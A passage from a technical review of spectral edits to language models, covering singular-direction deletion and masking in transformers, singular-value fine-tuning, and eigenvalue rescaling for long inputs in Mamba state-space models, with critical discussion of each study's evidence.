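Several Llama layers contribute to the drop in GSM8K accuracy. Editing one layer at a time lowered accuracy by between 4.9 points (layer 17) and 21.2 points (layer 20). The nine losses add up to 99.5 points, but editing all nine layers together lowered accuracy by only 34.3 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the model started at 57.8% and could not lose more than 57.8 points.

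Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in an encyclopaedia article do not require the model to keep track of several quantities. A model can predict nearly all of them as well as before and still fail at the few steps that decide a maths problem. The small rise in perplexity therefore does not show that the edit affects reasoning but leaves language alone.

The query–key edit also lowered accuracy on tests outside the five benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 61.8% on a long-text coreference test, which requires tracking which name or expression refers to which entity. It fell from 71.4% to 67.9% on a test of following instructions and from 76.8% to 74.9% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Shihab and colleagues built the coreference test by swapping names and numbers in GSM8K problem templates, although they describe it as non-mathematical. It is therefore weaker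 evidence of side effects outside mathematics than an independently written test would be.

They also weakened the top directions by degrees. In Llama's query and key matrices, scale factors of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 (complete removal) lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.9, 11.0, 19.2 and 25.1 points. Because the loss grew with each reduction, the result is unlikely to be an accident of complete removal. They did not test factors above 1, so it is unknown whether amplifying these directions would improve accuracy.

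### Why separate edits miss the product's directions

The attention score depends on the query–key product, but the main edit deletes the strongest directions of Q and K separately. These need not be the strongest directions of the product. Suppose that both matrices are diagonal, with these entries:

| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 3 | 5 |
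| QᵀK | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| QᵀK after deleting the top direction of Q and of K | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The product's strongest component is the second, with a singular value of 9, but Q's strongest is the first and K's is the third. Deleting the first from Q and the third from K removes the product's weaker components and leaves its strongest untouched. Real heads are not this extreme, but the example shows that even a very damaging edit to Q and K may provide little evidence about the product's top components.

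A second problem is that all four models use rotary position embeddings, which make the product's strongest directions vary with the distance between tokens. A fixed change to Q and K therefore cannot, in general, remove exactly the right component at every distance.

Shihab and colleagues therefore looked for changes to Q and K that best approximate deleting the product's own top 1% across many distances between tokens. They collected token pairs from 1,000 GSM8K training problems and calculated the ideal change to the product for each pair. An optimiser then searched for one change to Q and one to K that minimised the average relative error over all pairs. These changes could have no higher rank and no more total energy than the separate deletions. The edited model still computes attention normally.

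To test the result on new pairs, they measured how much of the actual change in the product lay in its top directions. This share was 0.44 to 0.52 with separate deletion and 0.72 to 0.79 with the optimised version. It was lower for distant tokens. In Llama, the share with the optimised version fell from 0.83 for nearby pairs to 0.74 for distant ones.

The optimised edit was also slightly more harmful, lowering scores in the four models by 2.6 to 3.2 points more than separate deletion did. Llama's average, for example, was 32.4 after the optimised edit and 35.1 after separate deletion. Shihab and colleagues see this as evidence of a link between the product's top directions and the damage. The link is real but modest. The share in the top directions rose by about 0.27, so scores fell by about 1 point for each additional 0.10. Their own regression estimates a fall of 6.8 points per 0.10. At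 that rate, the optimised edit should have lowered scores by some 18 points more than separate deletion. Low scores leave less room for further losses, which may explain some of the gap. But most of the damage had already occurred when only about half of the change lay in the product's top directions.

The share also measures only the direction of a change, so a tiny change in exactly the right direction would score 1 while deleting almost nothing. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues define a second measure, the remaining error relative to the ideal deletion, but they report no values for it. So the optimised edit targets the product's top components more accurately, but how completely it removes them is unknown.

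### Heavy-tailed attention scores

Shihab and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a few strong components might matter for attention. It concerns kurtosis, which measures how much rare extremes dominate a set of values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and distributions with higher kurtosis are often called heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed attention scores would let a head single out a few tokens, because softmax gives much more weight to the highest scores.

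At a fixed distance between tokens, the score is a sum of contributions from the product's singular components. Adding up many contributions of similar size tends to smooth out the extremes. If a few components dominate, extremes in their contributions survive in the total. The theorem expresses this as

kurtosis ≥ 3 + (1 − η)c / (Λ²r), with r = (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

Here r is roughly the number of components that share the energy. It is 64 for 64 equal singular values and close to 1 if one value dominates. c measures how heavy-tailed the components' separate contributions are before they are multiplied by their singular values, giving the strongest components the most weight. Λ is an upper limit on the variance of these contributions, and η accounts for dependence between components that counteracts heavy tails.

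The theorem therefore requires c to be positive, which means that the strong components' contributions must already be heavy-tailed on real text, so it does not derive heavy tails from the weights alone. Shihab and colleagues checked the conditions in the 39 selected layers and found support for them in 28. For Llama, the median values were c = 3.4, Λ = 1.36, η = 0.44 and r = 6.2, which guarantee a kurtosis of only 3.17. Shihab and colleagues say that the observed kurtosis was much higher, so the theorem cannot account for most of the heavy-tailedness in these layers.

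The theorem applies only to query–key scores before softmax. It does not cover the value, output and MLP matrices, where deletion also did serious harm, and it does not predict accuracy. A concentrated spectrum is also not enough for good performance. When the researchers kept all the singular values but paired them with different singular vectors, r stayed the same but performance fell.

Shihab and colleagues propose a longer chain of causes, in which concentrated components produce heavy-tailed scores, these focus attention on fewer tokens, focused attention retrieves the relevant information, and the model then makes fewer binding errors, such as giving one person's number of apples to another. They tested the model on 400 examples before and after the edit. Kurtosis fell by 31%, and the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, rose by 42%. The share of attention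 on relevant tokens fell by 18 percentage points, and binding errors rose from 12% to 33% of answers.

All four changes are in the predicted direction, but they follow from the same edit, and the researchers did not vary any link by itself. More diffuse attention may cause the binding errors, or damage to the heads may cause both separately. In a regression, accounting for entropy and attention to relevant tokens reduced the estimated direct effect of the edit by 46%. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this result is also descriptive, because other consequences of the edit could influence both attention and errors. Other kinds of error also increased, with answers that lost track of an intermediate result rising from 15% to 21% and arithmetic errors from 20% to 24%.

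## Learning which singular values to rescale

The deletion experiments choose components by the size of their singular values, but size is an unreliable guide to what a component does. Another approach keeps the singular directions fixed and learns the scale factors from examples. Some researchers use the learned factors to find which components a task requires, and others use them to improve a model's performance.

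### A mask on every singular direction

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the components that GPT-2 small needs for three simple tasks. They decomposed the query–key and output–value products of every head and both matrices of every MLP. They then learned a mask, a number between 0 and 1, for each singular component.

To include GPT-2's biases, Ahmad and colleagues append a 1 to each activation vector and store the bias b in an extra column of the matrix:

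[W b](x, 1) = Wx + b

The query–key product has biases on both sides, so it gains both a row and a column, but its rank stays at 64. The rank of the output–value product rises to 65 because each head's product also includes a twelfth of the layer's output bias.

For most components, a mask of 0 does not mean removal. The researchers also run GPT-2 on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer, and record its activations x′. A component of an output–value or MLP matrix with mask m then produces

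σ (v·(m x + (1 − m) x′)) u

When the mask m is 1, the component works normally, and when m is 0, it behaves as if the model had read the corrupted prompt. The exception is query–key products, where the mask only scales the component. All the scores in a head's row pass through one softmax, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that mixing in scores from the corrupted prompt could make a useful component look useless.

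Gradient descent adjusts the masks, but not GPT-2's weights, to minimise

KL(p ‖ pₘ) + λ Σ m

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities p and the masked model's pₘ. The second penalises the sum of all the masks, which pushes each mask towards 0 unless its component helps to reproduce p.

Removing a component with a low mask may still harm GPT-2's performance. One component of head 11.7 (layer 11, head 7) has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes words such as "her" and "herself", yet its mask on a pronoun task is about 0.00001. The input's overlap with this component averages 0.755 when the right answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she", so switching prompts barely changes its output. Scaling the component to 0, however, would remove a vector about 17 units long, while the high-mask gender components that the researchers list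 contribute 6 units or less on average. The low mask therefore means only that this component does not help to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

### Results on three tasks

In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the greater-than task, the model is given the year a period began, such as 1314, and the first two digits of the year it ended, and predicts the last two. In the pronoun task, the model completes "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't".

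| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A direction counts as masked if its mask is 0.01 or less. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions with nonzero singular values in these matrices, so the indirect-object mask keeps about 3,200 of them and the pronoun mask about 1,200. Ahmad and colleagues also report a higher masked share for the indirect-object task, 98.7%, but that figure includes roughly 200,000 directions whose singular values are zero.

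The pronoun result is the strongest. On the indirect-object task, accuracy fell by 9 points. The greater-than result is hard to interpret. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same top prediction, and it was only a third. But any later year is a correct answer, so the masked model could disagree with the full one and still be right. The researchers do not report the total probability on valid years, which would show whether the masked model can still do the task.

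They also state that the learned directions reproduce GPT-2's behaviour much better than the largest singular directions or random ones, but give no figures for this comparison. The heads that earlier research linked to the indirect-object task have higher average masks than other heads, which provides some independent support.

### Functions assigned to directions in head 9.6

Head 9.6 is one of those heads. Earlier researchers called it a "name mover" because it attends to a name and copies it to the output. Ahmad and colleagues looked at what individual components add to its attention scores and assigned functions to three of them:

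- The 1st component (mask 0.53) detects the start of the text, giving the first token a far higher score than any other.
- The 7th (mask 0.64) separates people and things from actions, adding 3.52 on average for words such as "Kevin" and −4.44 for words such as "gave".
- The 28th (mask 0.97) marks names, especially on first mention. It adds 5.22 for the first "Kevin" in a sentence and 2.07 for the second.

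The third label fits loosely, because the 28th component adds more for the word "and" (between 2.92 and 3.85) than for the second "Kevin".

All three labels are based only on scores, not on tests of what happens when one component changes. Such tests matter because scores can be a poor guide to a component's importance. In head 9.1 on the greater-than task, the 26th component gives its highest score to the last two digits of the year in 90.9% of prompts but has a mask of about 0.00003, while the 59th does so in only 81.8% of prompts and has a mask of 1.

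### Swapping and amplifying pronoun directions

The researchers intervened on some output–value components in the pronoun task. The overlap a between a component's input direction v and the attention-weighted input determines how far the component writes along its output direction u. In several late heads, u favours masculine or feminine words, and a depends on the gender of the person in the prompt. For one component of head 9.7, a averages 0.115 in "he" prompts and −0.453 in "she" prompts.

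The intervention replaces a with its average for the other gender, a′, and amplifies the singular value by a factor s. For each component, it adds

s σ (a′ − a) u

to the residual stream after the last layer. With s = 1 this is a pure swap. The component then contributes what it would contribute in an average prompt of the other gender, and no singular value changes. The table gives the results of swapping all the selected gender components. The gap is the logit of the right pronoun minus that of the opposite one.

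| Factor s | Gap, "he" prompts | Flipped to "she" | Gap, "she" prompts | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 (swap only) | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The flip rates leave out prompts where GPT-2's original prediction was some other word. The percentages correspond to 79 of the 150 "he" prompts and 106 of the 156 "she" prompts.

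The swap alone shows how much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt these components carry. If they carried all of it, the gap for "he" prompts would fall from 2.53 to about −2.84, the reverse of the gap for "she" prompts. The gap moved about two thirds of the way for "he" prompts but only about a third for "she" prompts, so most of the information that leads GPT-2 to "she" must reach the output by other routes.

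Amplification produces the complete reversal, but by pushing the components far outside their normal range. With its singular value of 8.87, the component of head 9.7 contributes an average of 1.0 along u in "he" prompts and −4.0 in "she" prompts. In an average "he" prompt, the edit changes this contribution to −4 at s = 1, −24 at s = 5 and about −100 at s = 20.

A reversal at such strengths is almost inevitable, because the researchers chose directions that favour one gender's words and added large multiples of them just before the unembedding. No later layer processes the edit, so the experiment measures only the direct effect on the logits, whereas a real change in layer 9 would also affect layers 10 and 11. The experiment also lacks a control that amplifies other directions by the same amount.

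Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions are "causal building blocks of transformer computation", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the method "does not yet fully elucidate the causal role of each direction". The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. The swap shows that a group of components has a causal effect on the choice of pronoun, at least through its direct contribution to the output. It doesn't show what each component does separately, or what would happen if the change passed through the rest of the network.

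### One vector of scale factors per skill

Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025), in *Transformer-Squared*, learned scale factors to improve models at particular tasks. Their method, singular value fine-tuning, multiplies each singular value σᵢ of a weight matrix by a number zᵢ and trains only these numbers. Unlike the masks, they can exceed 1. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. In the paper's comparison on Llama-3-8B, singular value fine-tuning trains about 580,000 numbers, while LoRA trains 35 million in the same kinds of layer.

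The model attempts problems from a training set and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE adjusts the scale factors to make rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues trained separate sets of scale factors for GSM8K (maths), MBPP-Pro (coding) and ARC-Easy (science).

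| Model | GSM8K | MBPP-Pro | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.9 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 89.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8 → 49.7 | 49.5 → 51.5 | 81.7 → 85.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.3 → 88.3 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 89.1 → 88.5 |

Accuracy depended heavily on the training objective. When Sun and colleagues trained the scale factors of Llama-3-8B's attention matrices by reinforcement learning, GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.2%. When they trained the same factors to predict the text of worked solutions, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

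The full system, Transformer², can choose scale factors for a new task in three ways. In the first, the model answers an ordinary question about which category the prompt belongs to, then loads the matching set of scale factors. The second is the same, except that the model sorts the prompt using scale factors trained for sorting. The third mixes the sets as z′ = Σ wₖzₖ and searches for the weights wₖ that work best on ten examples.

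On tasks outside the training sets, mixing raised Llama-3-8B from 24.5% to 25.5% on MATH (competition problems), from 61.0% to 63.0% on HumanEval (programming) and from 80.6% to 82.6% on ARC-Challenge. Choosing a single set sometimes lowered scores. Mistral's MATH score fell from 13.0% to 11.9% or 11.6%, depending on how the system sorted the prompts, whereas mixing raised it to 13.4%. The mixing results are somewhat inflated because Sun and colleagues tried several versions of the search and reported the one with the best test score.

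The weights also do not match the skill names very well. For MATH, the search gave the lowest of the three weights to the set trained on GSM8K's maths problems, in both Llama and Mistral.

Sakana AI, the company behind the work, describes the method in its post *Transformer²* as strengthening or weakening signals from different "brain" components. A transfer experiment suggests that part of the effect is less specific than that. Sun and colleagues applied Llama's scale factors to Mistral, matching components by rank, so that the factor for Llama's tenth-strongest component scaled Mistral's tenth-strongest. Mistral's score rose from 43.3% to 45.1% on HumanEval and from 71.8% to 72.0% on ARC-Challenge, but fell from 13.0% to 12.0% on MATH. Shuffling the factors within each matrix before applying them lowered all three scores, to 40.2%, 70.8% and 10.5% respectively.

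The gains are tiny (three of 164 problems on HumanEval), but the difference from shuffling is more consistent. The tenth component of a matrix in Llama and the tenth in Mistral have the same rank by strength, but there is no obvious reason for them to have the same function. The learned factors may therefore partly encode a general change in the balance between strong and weak components. Such a change can alter performance by itself, as Luan and colleagues found when they flattened the spectrum. One could test this by replacing each learned set of factors with a smooth curve that depends only on rank and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

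### Reweighting a fine-tuning update

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, rescaled the components of a LoRA update after its training had finished. They decomposed the added matrix ΔW, which had rank 16, and measured how sensitive the loss was to each component on 128 examples:

gₖ = uₖᵀ G vₖ

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. If gₖ is positive, a small increase in the singular value σₖ raises the loss, and if it is negative, an increase lowers it. The signed version of the method follows this rule, using

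σₖ′ = σₖ exp(−ηgₖ)

with one step size η for weakening components and another for strengthening them. It then rescales all the new values so that their sum stays the same. Another version, hard selection, ignores the sign, strengthening the components with the largest |gₖ| and weakening those with the smallest. It can therefore strengthen a component that is making the loss worse.

The edits covered the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in every layer, for a total of 1,024 scale factors in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. The random control rescaled the same number of components as hard selection, by the same factors, but picked the components at random. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and CommonsenseQA is multiple choice.

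| Model and test | Unedited update | Random | Hard selection | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 65.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama, IFEval | 30.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 17.3 |
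| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The signed edit produced the largest gain, 4.4 points for Llama on CommonsenseQA, and the largest drop, 41.7 points for Qwen on IFEval. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between lowering the loss on the examples and meeting IFEval's strict requirements. Keeping the sum of the singular values fixed limited the drop. Without that constraint, Qwen's score fell to 1.7%.

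They report that the best edit beat the original update in seven of the eight cases, but they chose the best edit using the test scores. The random edit also beat the original in five cases and tied in one, so many of the smaller gains may have little to do with measuring sensitivity. The gain on CommonsenseQA is harder to dismiss because the random edit added only 0.3 points there, but the random edit was matched in size to the hard-selection edit, not the signed one.

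### What the learned factors reveal

When a masked model still performs a task, the components it kept are sufficient for that task under the conditions of the experiment. This is weaker than showing that each component has a function. If either of two components provides enough evidence for the right answer, the penalty on masks will favour keeping just one, perhaps the one with the slightly larger effect, and the other will look irrelevant even though it does the same job. Ahmad and colleagues do not report whether repeated training runs select the same components, which would help reveal such cases.

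Finding scale factors that work also does not show that singular directions are the right units. Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Direction or Magnitude?*, trained coefficients for fixed directions in matrices added to Qwen2.5-3B. Average accuracy on commonsense questions was 84.3% with random directions and 84.6% with singular directions of the model's weights. Taking the input directions from the model's activations on the task gave about 85%. The experiment is only indirect evidence about masks, because these coefficients build a new matrix instead of rescaling existing components. But it shows that learned coefficients can work about as well with random directions as with singular ones. The equivalent test for masks would rotate the singular directions at random, learn new masks and compare how many components the model needs for the same KL divergence.

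In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Wen and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA update, froze its directions and relearned only the 196 scale factors, one per matrix. This gave 88.7% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the original update, which had 2.5 million trained parameters. Relearning the scale factors was enough because the earlier training had already found suitable directions.

Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to depend more on directions than on singular values. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) split the weight changes from further training of language models into a part that rescales the original singular components and a part that recombines their directions or adds new ones. They removed the rescaling part and tested the models on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the score, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained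 one.

In most of these cases the rescaling part was very small, so removing any change of that size would have done little. One case is more informative because its rescaling part was larger. Removing that part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random change of equal size lowered it by 15.2. The exception among the 25 was a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Removing the rescaling part lowered its score by 20.3 points, and the model often kept reconsidering its answer without finishing, using "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

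*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that further training multiplies all the singular values by nearly the same factor, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that the values stay almost fixed while the singular vectors rotate. Singular value fine-tuning instead keeps the vectors fixed and changes the values individually, so its success is poor evidence about how models acquire the same skills in ordinary training.

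## Rescaling the eigenvalues that set memory length in state-space models

Some eigenvalues in a state-space model set how quickly its memory fades, so researchers can calculate with simple algebra how rescaling them will change that memory, without running the model. The design of an attention head doesn't determine what a particular singular component will do, so researchers have to try edits or learn scale factors to find out.

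### Eigenvalues as decay rates

A transformer can look back at every earlier token. A state-space model reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size list of numbers, the state h, which each layer updates as follows:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at step t and yₜ is its output. B writes new information to the state and C reads from it. The transition matrix A determines how much of the old state is kept.

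If A has an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the state's component along that eigenvector by λ. After t steps, a fraction λᵗ remains. The half-life is ln(½)/ln(λ), which is about 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. Researchers have long used the same control in echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and untrained. They rescale the weight matrix so that its spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue magnitude) has a chosen value, often just below 1.

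Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a well-known family of language models of this kind. Its transition matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state fades at its own rate without mixing with the others. The eigenvalue at token t is

λₜ = exp(−aΔₜ)

where a is a positive number that stays fixed after training, and Δₜ is a step size that the layer computes from the current token. Mamba-2, the second version, uses a single a for each head.

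Multiplying a by a scale factor α changes the eigenvalue from λₜ to λₜ^α and divides the half-life by α. For λ = 0.99, α = 2 shortens the half-life from 69 steps to 34, and α = 0.5 lengthens it to 138. Because the factor acts on the exponent, α = 0 makes the memory permanent rather than erasing it, and a negative α would make old content grow at every token.

### Why long inputs might overload the state

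The published Mamba and Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and many of them predict text poorly on inputs several times longer. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, trace this failure to the eigenvalues. They argue that components with eigenvalues near 1 accumulate too much, while components with eigenvalues near 0 lose their content, so on long inputs the size of the state moves outside its range in training.

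The first half of the argument follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every step adds an independent random input with variance σ² to one component. After t steps, the expected square of that component is

σ²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − λ²ᵗ)/(1 − λ²)

The limit is about 50σ² for λ = 0.99 and 500σ² for λ = 0.999. Even at 0.999, the component has reached 98% of its limit by step 2,048, so longer texts would hardly change it. At λ = 0.9999, where the half-life is 6,931 steps, it has reached only 34% by step 2,048 and 96% by step 16,384. By this calculation, only components with half-lives comparable to the training length or longer cause the problem on longer texts.

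The second half of the argument, that the state vanishes as the eigenvalues approach 0, is wrong because Lu and colleagues integrate 1/(1 − λ²) incorrectly. The correct integral gives an expected squared state that approaches σ², the variance of the latest input. Such a component still carries the current token but forgets all earlier ones.

Measurements partly support the explanation. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest state norm on PG19, a collection of books, was 161 at 2K tokens, 166 at 4K, 876 at 8K and 1,241 at 16K. The state grew beyond the training length, but it jumped suddenly, whereas fixed eigenvalues would make it approach a limit gradually. The norm then levelled off, reaching 1,243 at 64K, while the model's perplexity rose from 116 at 16K to 1,479 at 64K. Something other than the largest norm must account for that later deterioration.

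### Choosing the scale factors

Lu and colleagues tried two versions of the edit. The simpler one multiplies A by the same number in every layer, with factors of 2 and 3 in their first tests. The other fits one factor per layer, using a procedure from MambaExtend, an earlier method that scales the step size Δ. The procedure starts with random factors between 0 and 1, nudges each up or down at random, and measures the model's loss with those nudges and with their opposites. The difference in loss indicates roughly how to adjust the factors. The model's own weights do not change. Calibration uses 20 texts of the length on which the model will be tested, so each length gets its own factors.

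The paper does not make entirely clear what the factors multiply. The main text describes scaling A, but captions refer to log(A). Multiplying a by one factor moves every eigenvalue in a layer in the same direction. Multiplying its logarithm turns a into a^α, which for α = 0.5 changes 0.01 to 0.1 and 9 to 3. The slowest components would then forget faster and the fastest more slowly. The researchers say they want to compress large eigenvalues and raise small ones, which a single factor on a cannot do within a layer.

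They present scaling A as better founded than scaling Δ. Yet the decay depends only on the product aΔₜ, so doubling either one changes the eigenvalues identically. The difference lies in the input term, because Mamba writes ΔₜBxₜ to the state:

- Scaling A: hₜ = exp(−αaΔₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ B xₜ
- Scaling Δ: hₜ = exp(−αaΔₜ) hₜ₋₁ + αΔₜ B xₜ

Given the same inputs, the second state is exactly α times the first. Both edits give the same spectrum, so if they perform differently at the same factor, the difference must come from the size of what the layer writes.

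### Results and the cost on short inputs

The table gives perplexity on PG19 at four input lengths.

| Model and edit | 2K | 8K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.3B, unedited | 9.52 | 25.49 | 115.65 | 1,479.45 |
| One constant factor on A | 11.12 | 12.47 | 12.71 | 13.22 |
| Calibrated factors on A | 4.38 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 4.72 |
| Calibrated factors on Δ | 4.34 | 3.44 | 5.00 | 27.50 |
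| Mamba 1.4B, unedited | 9.67 | 11.43 | 17.46 | 444.09 |
| One constant factor on A | 44.68 | 59.56 | 63.51 | 114.44 |
| Calibrated factors on A | 5.31 | 4.13 | 6.88 | 19.13 |
| Calibrated factors on Δ | 4.69 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 1,648.00 |

Rescaling by a constant factor nearly eliminates the collapse in Mamba-2 but raises perplexity at 2K by 17%. In the first-generation model, it raises perplexity at 2K more than fourfold and helps only on the longest texts. A larger Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters shows the same pattern, with perplexity at 2K rising from 8.66 to 28.80.

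The calibrated rows show no such loss, but they are hard to believe. The unedited Mamba-2 model was trained throughout to predict text at this length, so 48 scale factors fitted to 20 samples should not halve its perplexity there. Those rows may come from different text or a different way of scoring. Among these rows, scaling A works better than scaling Δ in Mamba-2 at 16K and beyond. In Mamba 1.4B, scaling Δ is better at every length up to 32K and fails only at 64K.

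On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, calibrating A raised the average score of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from 8.75 to 14.98, and calibrating Δ raised it to 13.60. Most of A's advantage came from two tests that require combining facts from several documents. All the scores are low, so the model still performs poorly after either edit.

The researchers also tested whether models could find a five-digit code hidden in a long text. For this test, they trained the factors on examples of 4,096 tokens, with a separate factor for each head in Mamba-2. Scaling A usually worked better than scaling Δ in Mamba-2 and in the larger Mamba models, and about as well as retraining all the weights.

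### Other explanations for the collapse

The most direct challenge comes from an experiment in which a model improved while its states became larger. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) continued training Mamba-2 models, usually starting each sequence from the final state of an unrelated text instead of from zeros. After 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, the models handled 32K tokens without the collapse. In the 130-million-parameter model whose states they measured, the state norm was higher than before at almost every position, but it no longer changed much beyond the training length.

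Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that models fail because their states are unfamiliar, not because they are large. They also compared a model's predictions with and without the beginning of a text, and found that failing models depended far too heavily on the earliest tokens. Shortening the half-lives should reduce that dependence, and it can bring states back into the familiar range even if their size was not the problem. The success of Lu and colleagues' edit is therefore compatible with either explanation.

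*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) offers another explanation, that a state too large for the training length lets a model do well without learning to forget. Its evidence is that Mamba-2 can forget early in training but gradually loses the ability. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, could not reproduce the role of state size. They trained small Mamba models to rebuild drawings of characters from image patches. Reconstruction quality collapsed at about four times the maximum number of patches used in training, regardless of state size. The same models tolerated about 16 times the usual number of queries, which pass through the state but add no information about the image. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine when a model fails.

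Work on hybrid models, which combine Mamba layers with attention, supports Lu and colleagues. In *From Collapse to Control*, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute these models' failure partly to uncontrolled state growth. They correct it by rescaling Mamba's cumulative decay with a fixed formula that requires no training.

In Mamba-3, a newer version, the size of the state depends on the angles of the eigenvalues as well as their magnitudes. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model keeps predicting well on long inputs where Mamba-2 gets worse. Its layers shrink pairs of state values by a factor ρ and rotate them by an angle θ that depends on the input, which gives the complex eigenvalues ρ(cos θ ± i sin θ). Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, set all the angles to zero in trained models and left ρ, and therefore every decay rate,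 unchanged. The typical size of the state at 64K still rose by 24% in one variant and 20% in another. Without rotation, old content lines up more closely with new inputs and adds to them.

Perplexity at 64K rose much more, from 20.6 to 851 and from 20.5 to 309. Models that Liang and Song trained without rotation stayed stable at the same length, so long texts do not require it. Some of the damage came from a mismatch between parts of the layer that had been trained together. Over the last 100 tokens of a 64K text, removing the rotation only from writing raised the first variant's perplexity ninefold, and removing it only from reading raised it twelvefold, but removing it from both only doubled it. Changing a decay rate could cause the same kind of mismatch, since B and C were trained with the original rate.

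### Negative eigenvalues and parity

Standard Mamba allows only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, show that this prevents such models from tracking parity, which means reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. One state value is enough if its eigenvalue can be −1:

- On reading 0, keep the state: h stays as it was.
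- On reading 1, flip it: h becomes −h + 1.

Parity, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, starts at 0 and flips with each 1. If all the eigenvalues are real and non-negative, a long run of 1s instead makes the state settle down or grow steadily, so with finite precision the layer eventually cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones. Grazzi and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite number of layers. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, at least in a product of successive transition matrices.

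They extended the range to [−1, 1] by replacing each eigenvalue s with 2s − 1, then trained models on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 256. Mamba's best score rose from 0.000, the score for guessing, to 1.000. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) emphasises that the eigenvalue must also depend on the input, because the state should flip on a 1 and stay the same on a 0. In Liang and Song's experiments, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity when its rotation angles depended on the input and 4% when they were fixed.

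Allowing negative eigenvalues changes what a model can learn during training, rather than editing a finished model. Applying 2s − 1 to a trained Mamba would turn an eigenvalue of 0.99 into 0.98 and one of 0.5 into 0, which would shorten its memory without enabling it to compute parity. The eigenvalue range is a design choice in state-space models, whereas nearly every attention head has negative eigenvalues in its symmetric part whatever it learns.

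### How far the prediction reaches

The causal interpretation is firmer than in attention because the update equation specifies what the eigenvalue does, so nobody has to interpret a direction from a word list. The equation also gives a quantitative prediction, that doubling *a* halves the half-life. Algebra also guaranteed the brighter diagonal in Migliarini's experiment, but a self-score affects a head only through softmax, where it competes with all the other scores, whereas each component in a Mamba layer fades independently. Lu and colleagues also ran their edited models, so they could have found that shorter memories made no difference to long texts.

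Showing that long half-lives cause the collapse requires more evidence. If they do, rescaling only the components with half-lives near or above the training length should provide most of the benefit, and shuffling the calibrated factors between layers should destroy it. Lu and colleagues don't report either test or the values of the calibrated factors.

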